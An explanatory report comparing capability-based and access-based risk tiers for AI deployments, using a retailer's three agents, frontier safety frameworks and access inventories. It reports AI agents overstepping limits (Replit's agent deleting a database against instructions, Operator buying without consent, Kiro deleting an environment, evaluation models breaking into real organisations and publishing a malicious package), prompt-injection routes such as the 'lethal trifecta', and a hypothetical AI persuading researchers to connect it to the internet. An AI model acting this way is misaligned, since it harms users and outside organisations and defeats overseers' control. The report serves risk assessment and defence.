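# Classifying AI deployments by what they can access or by what the model can do

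## Two things a risk tier can describe: the model and the deployment

A risk tier is a class that determines which safeguards an AI system needs, including how much testing it gets before release, how tight its security must be, and whether a person has to approve its actions. There are two common ways to assign one. Companies that build the most capable models classify the models by their dangerous capabilities, under published policies generally called frontier safety frameworks. Organisations that use those models more often classify their deployments. A deployment is one model connected to particular tools, data, permissions and users for a particular use, and its tier depends on what the model can access in that setup.

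The two methods can disagree about the same software.

### One model in three deployments

Suppose an online retailer licenses one large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, and uses it in three ways.

- Deployment A is a chat assistant without tools. Staff type questions, the model answers in text, and nothing further happens unless a person acts on the answer.
- Deployment B is a coding agent. It works in a repository, which holds the company's source code, and runs commands through a shell, a text interface to a computer's operating system. It has test credentials, which open a practice copy of the company's systems with made-up customers in it.
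- Deployment C is an operations agent that keeps the live shop running. It has production credentials, which open the real systems. Its memory lasts from one job to the next, and it can start other agents and hand them work.

Some of these words have looser meanings elsewhere. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and acts in an environment. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no agreed definition, but says that most agents do some planning of their own and act over several steps towards a user's goal. A tool is software that an agent uses to act, for instance to search the web, write to a database or make a payment. One agent can be another agent's tool, which is how C delegates. A credential is a secret key or token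 that an agent uses to prove its identity to a service or another agent, so anyone who steals it can act under the agent's name.

Model-based tiering puts A, B and C in one tier because they all use the same model. Access-based tiering puts them in three tiers, with A at the bottom and C at the top. Neither result is wrong, because the model's tier describes what the model could do if given everything it needed, while the deployment's tier describes what it can do with the access it has in that deployment.

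### Ability, means and permission

Most of the vocabulary for distinguishing the model from its deployment comes from Apollo Research, a London organisation that evaluates AI systems. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir et al., 2024) traces AI systems' effects on the world back to their causes. Two of the causes it separates are what a system is able to do and what its surroundings let it do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) adopts and extends this scheme.

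A capability is what a model can do at its best, when well prompted and given the resources it needs. Sharkey and colleagues call this "absolute" capability, and contrast it with what a system can do now with the resources it has. A chatbot in storage that isn't loaded on any computer still has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, although it can't currently hold one.

A propensity is what a model tends to do in realistic use. For example, many language models usually decline to write abusive text, but they are capable of writing it, since users who trick them past their training can get it. Propensities are harder to test than capabilities. One demonstration in any setting proves that a model has a capability, but a claim about what it tends to do needs a representative sample from an enormous range of possible settings.

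An affordance is a resource or opportunity that an AI system can use to affect the world, such as a shell, a mailbox or internet access. A permission authorises the system to use an affordance within limits, such as read-only access or a requirement that a person approve each payment.

Email shows the difference between capabilities, affordances and permissions. The model in deployment A can write a convincing message asking a supplier to send its invoices to a new address, and it has this capability to the same degree as the model in C. But A has no mailbox, so a member of staff would have to copy the message out and send it. Without changing the model, the retailer could give it an affordance by connecting a mailbox, then set permissions that let it read and draft emails but leave sending to a person.

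Stix and colleagues work through a fuller version of the case, an assistant that summarises and answers a user's mail. The proposed design gives it access to the internet and to the user's mail, calendar and files, with permission to read, send and delete messages and to download attachments. They remove internet access, because the user can supply whatever a reply needs. They also remove deletion, since archiving tidies an inbox just as well and leaves the mail recoverable. An assistant that can read any file and send mail could leak any file by attaching it to a message, so they suggest limiting the assistant to a single folder or having the user approve each message. The leak requires both affordances, so a reviewer who judged each alone could easily approve both.

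The risk from the same access also depends on where the system is used. Stix and colleagues use "deployment context" to mean a system's intended use and the environment in which it runs. In their example, a model in the armed forces poses a quite different level of risk inside a targeting system than when it transliterates archival documents.

Autonomy also needs a place in this scheme. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines it as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without its user, and treats it as a developer's choice that need not depend on the agent's ability or tools. For example, an agent with dozens of tools may stop for approval at every step, while one with only a calculator may run all day unsupervised. IMDA makes a similar distinction for a software engineering agent, which might need a person's consent each time it browses the web or modifies files, or might do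 all of that and release the finished code by itself. Autonomy therefore depends partly on permissions, since a required approval is a permission. The rest depends on the agent's instructions, which may set a fixed procedure or leave the planning to the model.

Ability and surroundings are slightly harder to separate than the retailer's example suggests. Sharkey and colleagues count standing prompts and searchable databases as parts of the AI system because these can change what it can do. A model with no skill at breaking into computers may gain some from a prompt containing the manual for an attack program. The lasting memory in deployment C could presumably add abilities too, in which case C would slowly become more capable than A even though both run on the same model.

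Frameworks also differ in what they mean by "capability". *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which sets out a risk framework from Singapore's government technology agency, calls executing code or altering an agent's permissions a "capability", and uses "affordance" for the components and design of the system. IMDA gives "capabilities" as another name for the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow. A tier that either document would call capability-based is largely access-based in Apollo's terms.

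### Granted access and reachable access

Harm depends on a deployment's reachable access, which is everything the system can actually get to. Anyone tiering a deployment will probably begin instead with its granted access, the affordances and permissions the deployer meant to give.

An agent can have much more access than it should. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, attributes excess access to misconfiguration, overly broad entitlements and roles that agents inherit unintentionally. One of its examples is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. An agent can also keep using a right it should have lost if the system checks its authorisation only once, at start-up.

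Suppose a developer at the retailer once left a production key in a settings file in the repository. Deployment B's granted access still ends at the practice systems, but its reachable access includes the real customer database, so an accurate access-based tier would put it close to C. The model could also cause harm without intending to. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. If a model issues a command to clear out old records, the account under which the command runs determines whose records are deleted.

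Reachable access also depends on the model, so the two kinds of tier are not fully separate. Sharkey and colleagues treat ability and affordances as independent, meaning either can increase without the other. They expect this independence to weaken in very capable systems, which are more attractive to thieves and better able to copy themselves out of a developer's computers. Their example is a dangerous system that can interact with the world only through a terminal for talking to researchers. If it is persuasive enough, it may convince them to connect it to the internet. A list of granted access that is accurate for a weak model can therefore understate what a strong one could reach.

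### Accidents, misuse and attacks

Harm from an AI system also differs by who intended it. In an accident, nobody intended the harm. In misuse, the person instructing the system intended it. In an attack on the agent, an outsider who intends harm redirects a system that is working for someone else.

Stix and colleagues cite two accidents that happened to real users. In a case involving the software company Replit, an AI system deleted an entire database after being told not to modify the code. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought a product when its user had asked only for the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before purchases. The harm in both cases was small and easy to contain, but the cases show how access changes how much damage a mistake can do. Chen and colleagues observe that a local error in a conversation often remains text, while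 the same error in live software can delete a file or leak a secret.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives a hypothetical example of misuse. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, which record traffic that an investigator would want to see. The agent does both. Misuse can also require very little access. If a chat assistant like A gives someone instructions for making a biological weapon, any harm happens outside the deployment, through that person's own actions.

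Attacks on agents often use prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a phishing email might get an agent that monitors a mailbox to download malware. The attacker could instead compromise a minor tool that the agent relies on and use it to act with the agent's authority.

If a model caused harm while pursuing an aim of its own, the case would fit this division badly. It would count as an accident because no person intended the harm, but "accident" seems too mild a word. Stix and colleagues class both this kind of misalignment and ordinary faults as malfunctions, but treat them as separate types.

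These categories give some reason to expect that neither tier will work best in all of them. A list of access gives almost no information about the risk from the weapon instructions, because A has no access to list. The model's tier is the same for an agent that can delete the real database and one that can delete only the practice copy. This argument rests on examples, and incident records could still contradict it.

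### Why both kinds of tier exist

A developer has to choose safeguards before it knows what customers will build. The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to providers of the general-purpose models that pose the widest risks, and does not cover AI systems as such. Providers that sign must define risk tiers, describe the safeguards each tier would require, and confirm the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. At that point the developer can directly examine only the model, so it sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards must be in place.

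Even so, a model's tier usually depends partly on guesses about access. The Code expects providers to consider other software that may incorporate the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers must look at propensities and affordances as well as capabilities.

The deployer is in almost the opposite position. The retailer cannot retrain the model and may know little about how its maker tested it, but it decides which keys to hand over. IMDA wrote its framework for organisations in this position. Its risk factors include access to sensitive data, whether the agent can alter data or only read it, whether anyone can undo its actions, and how complex its task is. The list is openly incomplete, but it notably omits the underlying model's ability. The Australian Cyber Security Centre similarly holds that an agent's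 privileges directly determine the level of risk it can introduce. Stix and colleagues recommend working on access for now because researchers have yet to agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control.

The choice also affects regulation. Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds serious objections to regulating either models or uses. Powerful systems now combine several models with other software, so a rule aimed at any single model has the wrong target. Rules about use fall first on the companies deploying AI, but they also affect developers because compliance costs deter customers. The objection to use-based rules applies only partly to rules based on access, since use is a broader notion. The objection to model-based rules applies directly to deployment C, which can start other agents that may run on different models.

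The retailer thus has one tier from the developer and three from its own review, and has to decide how much to rely on each. That depends first on which tier better predicts actual incidents, and for which kinds of harm. When the two tiers disagree, as they do for A and may for B, the retailer also has to decide how to use them together to choose its safeguards.

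## Reading the model's tier from capability thresholds

The retailer has neither an unrestricted copy of the model nor the specialists to test one, so it has to work out the model's tier from what the developer publishes. This is usually a frontier safety framework, which sets the thresholds in advance, and a system card, which reports how a particular model did in testing.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, counted twelve developers with published safety frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds first. Of the three best-known frameworks, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the company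 still bases its approach to the most serious risks on it.

### From a harm to an ability

A developer starts by choosing which harms to guard against. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. A risk qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's policy likewise covers only catastrophic risks.

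These standards describe harms far larger than any a retailer would worry about. Deployment C could delete every customer record and bankrupt the retailer, and the damage would still fall far short of them. A low tier under one of these frameworks is therefore no evidence that an agent is safe to run the shop.

The developer next asks what currently stops people from causing the harm, and which model ability would remove that obstacle. For chemical and biological weapons that already exist, one obstacle is that most people lack the skill to make them. Anthropic therefore sets its first threshold at systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Its example of a basic background is an undergraduate science degree.

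Anthropic's second threshold covers new weapons, where the obstacle is a shortage of top experts. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" this work needs. The threshold applies to a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, but would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic's system cards call the two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

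OpenAI has two levels for each area, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. OpenAI assumes here that the model has tools, so even a threshold defined by capability can include an assumption about access.

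Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0 of its framework (September 2025), a model reaches the first level for weapons of mass destruction if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and so adds to expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift is the improvement over what the same people could do without the model. In version 3.1, the company added another kind of level in some areas, Tracked Capability Levels (Google DeepMind, 2025).

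### From test results to safeguards

To measure the most a model can do, testers remove anything that would limit it. They may use a "helpful-only" version, which has had less training to refuse harmful requests, and switch off the filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers. They also give it good prompts and suitable tools. The tests range from automated problems to exercises in which experts work with the model for days. Some tests are themselves risky. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes tests in which Claude models broke into three organisations' real systems.

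Weak prompting can make a model look less able than it is. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) lists shortcomings from the policy's first year, including evaluations that lacked basic techniques such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the resulting error was probably small. Still, a model may fail a test only because the testers didn't find the right approach.

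The developer then compares the results with the threshold, usually without a fixed pass mark. Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. The developer therefore has to weigh different kinds of evidence, and may end up unsure. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had yet to release. This is a much weaker finding than that a model has the ability, so it matters which one a developer has reported.

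The last step is to apply the safeguards that go with the threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Once a model reaches a relevant level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before an external launch. A safety case is a detailed, evidence-backed argument that the developer has reduced the risks to a manageable level.

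For CB-1, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers, which are separate AI models that detect and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways round its defences, and it secures the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and are needed to run a copy. For CB-2, it plans to extend protections at least this strong to more kinds of use. It also recommends that the industry protect such models to roughly the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, which is meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers.

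The link between threshold and safeguard is looser than it once was. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026 the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and it says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. That may be right, but the change means that readers can't assume from a model's tier that the recommended safeguards are in place. They have to confirm this in the system card or the periodic risk report that Anthropic now publishes.

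Outsiders also have few ways to check the judgement itself. According to a commentary on the April update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update is an improvement overall, but the framework still depends on internal judgement, with little external accountability.

### Anthropic's biology judgements in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic bases this largely on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2.

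If the retailer had licensed Opus 5.5, deployments A, B and C would all be at CB-1. All three would also have the "expanded" biological safeguards that Anthropic had already applied to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. These cover more kinds of use, as the policy prescribes for CB-2, so Anthropic seems to have adopted part of the CB-2 response without concluding that any model had crossed that threshold. This is sensible if the judgement is close, and it had been close for a while. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic called its finding on CB-2 "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

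A model can give such people significant help and still be under the threshold because of how the threshold is worded. In March 2025, Anthropic described its higher threshold as the ability to "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". It rewrote the threshold in May 2026, saying that the new version better tracked the threat it was concerned about. The current test is whether a model can replace rare specialists, and helping a team that already has some expertise is not enough to meet it. A model might plausibly have met the old description without meeting the new one, so readers need to know which version of the policy was in force to interpret "CB-2 not crossed".

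Anthropic made the same judgement in November about Claude Mythos 5.2, a stronger model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces much of the evidence. Teams used the model on two difficult scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, and graders scored the teams' reports. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in the rare earths scenario. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, which was released seven weeks earlier.

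According to passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), however, no report on any model so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. The model had evidently saved the teams a great deal of time without supplying a leading specialist's judgement. The lack of judgement matters more than the time saved, because CB-2 is about replacing such specialists.

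Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have put it above that threshold. Each model does moderately better than the last, and Anthropic then decides whether the difference matters. Mowshowitz expects a sudden jump eventually, when somebody finds a way around the models' typical failings, and is not convinced that these tests would catch it beforehand. The comparison used for Opus 5.5 has this weakness too. If each model is judged safe because it is only a little better than the one before, the small improvements could add up to a large one.

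Repeating the tests also takes a lot of work. In its *Review of the CB Risk Determination* for Mythos 5.1, the group MCNAIR notes the reliance on labor-intensive evaluations. As far as MCNAIR could tell, the newest automated test for CB-2 was from May 2026, when Anthropic used an RNA sequence design task to assess Claude Opus 4.8.

### Does measured ability become real help?

Most of this evidence comes from tests on a computer or from experts reading reports. Making a weapon also takes practical skill, and a model that answers every question about growing cells may be little help to someone whose cultures keep dying.

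Hong and colleagues examined this gap in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory either with AI models or with only the internet. The tasks together resembled reverse genetics, a way of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, not a significant difference.

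Those percentages come to only four or five people in each group, so the trial could have detected only a large effect on completion. By contrast, the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not significantly. A pooled analysis estimated its chance of success on a typical task at about 1.4 times that of the other group, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial help.

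The trial bears on CB-1, the threshold for people with basic technical training. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models with high scores on biology tests did not turn novices into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, or about users who have had another year of practice with AI. The trial did not address CB-2, which concerns teams that already have laboratory experience.

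Overestimating a model's real-world help has a downside, because classifiers block legitimate work as well as dangerous requests. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. It kept the blocks on work that could serve both good and harmful ends, such as virology and toxicology. This hardly matters for a shop, but a hospital running the same model could have parts of its ordinary work blocked because of the model's tier.

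### Where the frameworks already consider deployment

All three frameworks consider more than the model itself. In Anthropic's table, one entry under "Capability or usage threshold" depends heavily on usage. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and conceal what they are doing. The concern is that such a system could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A model that only answered questions would not meet this description, however capable it was.

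Anthropic expects the description to fit AI companies first, since models there may be able to influence how their successors are trained and tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore treats catastrophic harm from this kind of misalignment as less likely in customers' use than in use inside the company. The policy also requires a risk report to cover certain models deployed only internally, including at least those the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

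The other two developers make similar allowances. Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI counts important agents that it uses only internally among the systems it must assess. It also reassesses an existing model if a significant change in deployment, such as releasing the weights or letting customers train the model further, makes the earlier assessment outdated.

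Trusted users may get a less restricted version. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable is available to everyone because it has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. The retailer would presumably get Fable, and a vaccine laboratory might get Mythos. Both would read the same capability findings in the system card, but their versions would refuse quite different requests.

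These arrangements fall well short of the access-based tiering the retailer needs. Verification determines who may ask the model for help with dangerous subjects. It does not affect whether an agent can delete a database, and Anthropic would have no reason to know that deployment C holds production credentials.

A system card may still contain findings that matter to such a deployment, outside the part that sets the tier. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated, and it helped most often with legitimate security work. On every prompt injection test in the card, it did about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better. These findings about propensity would interest whoever runs B or C much more than the biological weapons result, so the retailer should read the rest of the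 card as well as the tier.

### Harm that a list of access cannot limit

The model's tier is most useful when the deployer's restrictions make no difference. One such case is harm that needs only text, like the weapon instructions someone might get from deployment A. A less capable model, or safeguards on what the model will answer, could reduce that risk. The developer tests the model to decide how strong the safeguards need to be.

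Someone could also steal the weights, run the model on their own computers, and connect it to whatever they like. The retailer's and developer's permissions would no longer apply, nor would the classifiers. Both of Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons therefore come with recommendations about theft as well as use, and the recommended security is stronger for more capable models.

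When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can legally get the same control over the model that a thief would get by stealing them. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Once the weights became public on November 4, Moonshot could not require anyone to keep the model off a network or withdraw access from a customer who misused it. Changing the model before release was one of the few measures that would still work after other people had the weights.

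The measure had a modest effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro remained far better at hacking than the previous model, which had scored 33%. Other people may also be able to restore some of the lost skill through further training. The developer of an open model would do well to set its tier by what users could get the model to do with reasonable effort, since someone will probably try.

### Training compute as a substitute for testing

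Testing is slow, so regulators need a way to decide which models to test. They usually use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its developer has additional duties.

Compute is useful as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts, it is a single number, and no one has to test the model for dangerous capabilities to get it. More compute has also generally meant a more capable model. The presumption is only a starting point, because a developer can contest it and the European Commission can designate models on other grounds. One of the Commission's criteria is which tools the model can access, so the Act also gives some weight to access.

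But a given amount of training compute produces more capable models each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^24 next year and about 2.8 × 10^23 the year after. A threshold fixed at 10^25 would miss both later models, although they would be as capable as the first.

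Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave some support to this worry in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the figures. These models may well be above the EU's line, but a line at 10^26 would have missed most of them. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. It can be that important and still be a poor guide to what any one model can do, since a company can use computing power to find better methods as well as for the final training run.

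Compute also can't show which abilities a model has. Moonshot lowered its model's hacking score by changing the data, and a count of operations would not reflect that change. The retailer can use the compute figure to decide which models to test, but shouldn't treat it as a tier.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A more basic objection to capability thresholds is that people ultimately care about risk rather than ability, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses. A risk threshold states directly how much risk is too much. For instance, it might require that a model not increase the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a proxy for a risk threshold, and it can be a poor one, because the same ability is more dangerous when many people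 want to misuse it and less dangerous when defenders are well prepared.

Koessler and colleagues considered risk thresholds more principled for this reason, but harder to evaluate reliably. To apply one, a developer would have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how many would succeed anyway, and how much damage they would do. There is little data on any of this. The paper recommended choosing an acceptable level of risk, using it to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds to make decisions.

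In 2026, developers consider both capability and risk. Google DeepMind mentions expected harm in a capability level, which makes it partly a risk threshold. In its risk reports, Anthropic assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. But the thresholds themselves still mostly describe what a model can do, for a strong practical reason. A developer can test an ability before release, when it can still add safeguards or hold the model back, but it only learns later how often people misuse the model. This reason for relying on capability is weaker for the retailer, which can examine an agent's connections before switching it on.

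## Listing what a deployment can touch

The retailer can examine an agent's connections only if somebody has written them down. An access inventory lists them, with a row for each tool and a few entries for the deployment as a whole. IMDA advises organisations to set an agent's limits at the planning stage. The inventory is also easiest to write then, because removing a tool that nobody relies on yet takes almost no work.

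### What to record for each tool

For each tool, the list records whether it reads or writes, whose credential it uses, what data it reaches, whether anyone can undo its actions, and who sees those actions.

The tool's publisher may already have supplied the first entry. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, has four optional labels for whether a tool only reads, whether its changes can destroy something, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool interacts with anything outside a closed system. The repeat label matters for a refund tool because an agent that retries after a delay might pay a customer twice. Labels left blank default to the riskiest value, which is a good rule for the inventory too. But the labels are only hints, and a dishonest publisher can mark a tool read-only when it deletes files, so the retailer should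 copy them only from publishers it trusts.

An agent that uses an employee's account has all of that employee's rights, including those the agent's task doesn't need. If several agents share a key, the logs won't show which one acted. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys, keeping a register of agents and their roles, and regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running.

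Under data, the retailer should list everything the credential opens, even if the job needs only part of it. This is hardest for general tools. Chen and colleagues point out that two sets of actions can look equally powerful but differ greatly in how much damage they can do, how easy they are to audit, and whether anyone can reverse them. A shell is one line in an inventory, but an agent can use it to open every file its account can open and to try any password it finds.

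Whether anyone can undo an action often depends on something outside the tool. A repository keeps old versions of the code, so a bad change is easy to reverse. A deleted database can be recovered only from a backup, which doesn't help if the same credential can delete the backup too. Nobody can unsend an email. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wants a person to approve actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as deleting critical records, so this entry also helps the retailer decide which actions need approval.

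The last entry should name a person or team and say how soon they would notice a problem. A log is of little use if nobody reads it, and it can mislead even people who do, because if an attacker takes over an agent, the records show a trusted account doing things it has the right to do. The retailer should also note whether the agent can edit its own logs.

### What to record for the whole deployment

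Some access doesn't belong to any one tool. The inventory therefore also needs entries for memory, network routes, untrusted text and other agents.

The memory entry covers what the agent keeps between jobs and who can influence it. An instruction hidden in Monday's email could end up in the agent's notes and affect what it does on Friday. Network routes are the addresses the agent can connect to. The OpenAI incident below shows why the retailer should also record what each internal service on the list can connect to.

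Untrusted text is anything the agent reads that an outsider could have written, such as emails, web pages and error reports. It also includes replies from tools, since a tool can send the model instructions along with its results.

The entry for other agents lists the agents that the deployed agent can message, start or instruct, and the credentials it passes to them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents may start other agents in ways their operators don't see. It recommends that every delegation have an expiry time and leave a record of who granted what.

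The retailer then has to consider the entries together, as with the email assistant that could both read files and send mail. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers use programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. A single prompt injection could make such an agent fetch the data and send it out. Researchers have demonstrated this by using a malicious calendar event description against an agent with a calendar tool and a tool for running code.

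### The inventory for deployments B and C

Suppose the retailer fills in the inventory from its own set-up documents. For the tools, it might look like this.

| Tool | Read or write | Credential | Data | Way to undo | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: repository | Both | Agent's own account | Source code and its history | Restore an old version | Developers, before release |
| B: shell | Both | Agent's own account and test credentials | Practice shop with made-up customers | Rebuild the test machine | Nobody routinely; commands go to a log |
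| B: package service | Read | One key for all coding agents | Software packages | Rebuild the test machine | Nobody routinely; the log shows only the shared key |
| C: shop database | Both | Production key | Real customers and orders | Restore last night's backup | Operations staff, through alerts |
| C: hosting console | Both | An engineer's role | Live servers and their settings | Rebuild the servers, but lose sales meanwhile | Operations staff, through alerts |
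| C: support mailbox | Both | Shared staff account | Customers' messages | None for sent mail | Recipients, and support staff later |

The entries for each deployment as a whole are shorter.

| | B: coding agent | C: operations agent |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | None after a job ends | Notes that last from job to job |
| Network routes | Package service only | Live systems and the internet |
| Untrusted text | Packages and their documentation | Customers' emails, error reports, web pages |
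| Other agents | None | Starts helpers and passes them its credentials |

C has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, since it holds customer records, reads customers' emails and can send mail. B seems much safer. It reads some untrusted text, but it has no real customer data and no obvious way to send anything out.

However, both tables list only granted access. They omit the production key that a developer left in B's repository, because nobody meant to give it to the agent. Several recent incidents show how much such a list can leave out.

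### Inherited access: Amazon's Kiro

In December 2025, a tool that customers use to track their spending on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, stopped working in one region. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes. Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

Amazon rejects that explanation and attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

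The dispute is mostly about blame. Amazon's statement doesn't describe what Kiro did, but the company accepts that the role allowed too much. Amazon fairly points out that a person could have made the same mistake. That supports looking at access, because the role determined how much damage was possible, whoever was using it. An inventory that recorded only that Kiro asks first by default would have missed the problem. To find it, a reviewer would have had to record whose role the agent used and look up what that role allowed. Deployment C's hosting console also runs under an engineer's role, so the retailer should check that row the same way.

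Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. In this inventory, that changes a permission but not the model or its tools.

### Access that nobody knew was there: Anthropic's evaluations

The break-ins that Anthropic reported on July 30, 2026 began with a mistake about what its models could access. In the tests involved, a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

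Anthropic found the error when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In four of the six, the made-up target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The package remained there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

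The earliest of these incidents was in April. When Anthropic contacted the organisations in late July, neither of the two it reached had noticed anything.

No model had to defeat a barrier to get online. The attacks used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. Someone could have found the mistake by trying to open a web page from inside the test machine. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The UK AI Security Institute's incident in August had a different cause, since its testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

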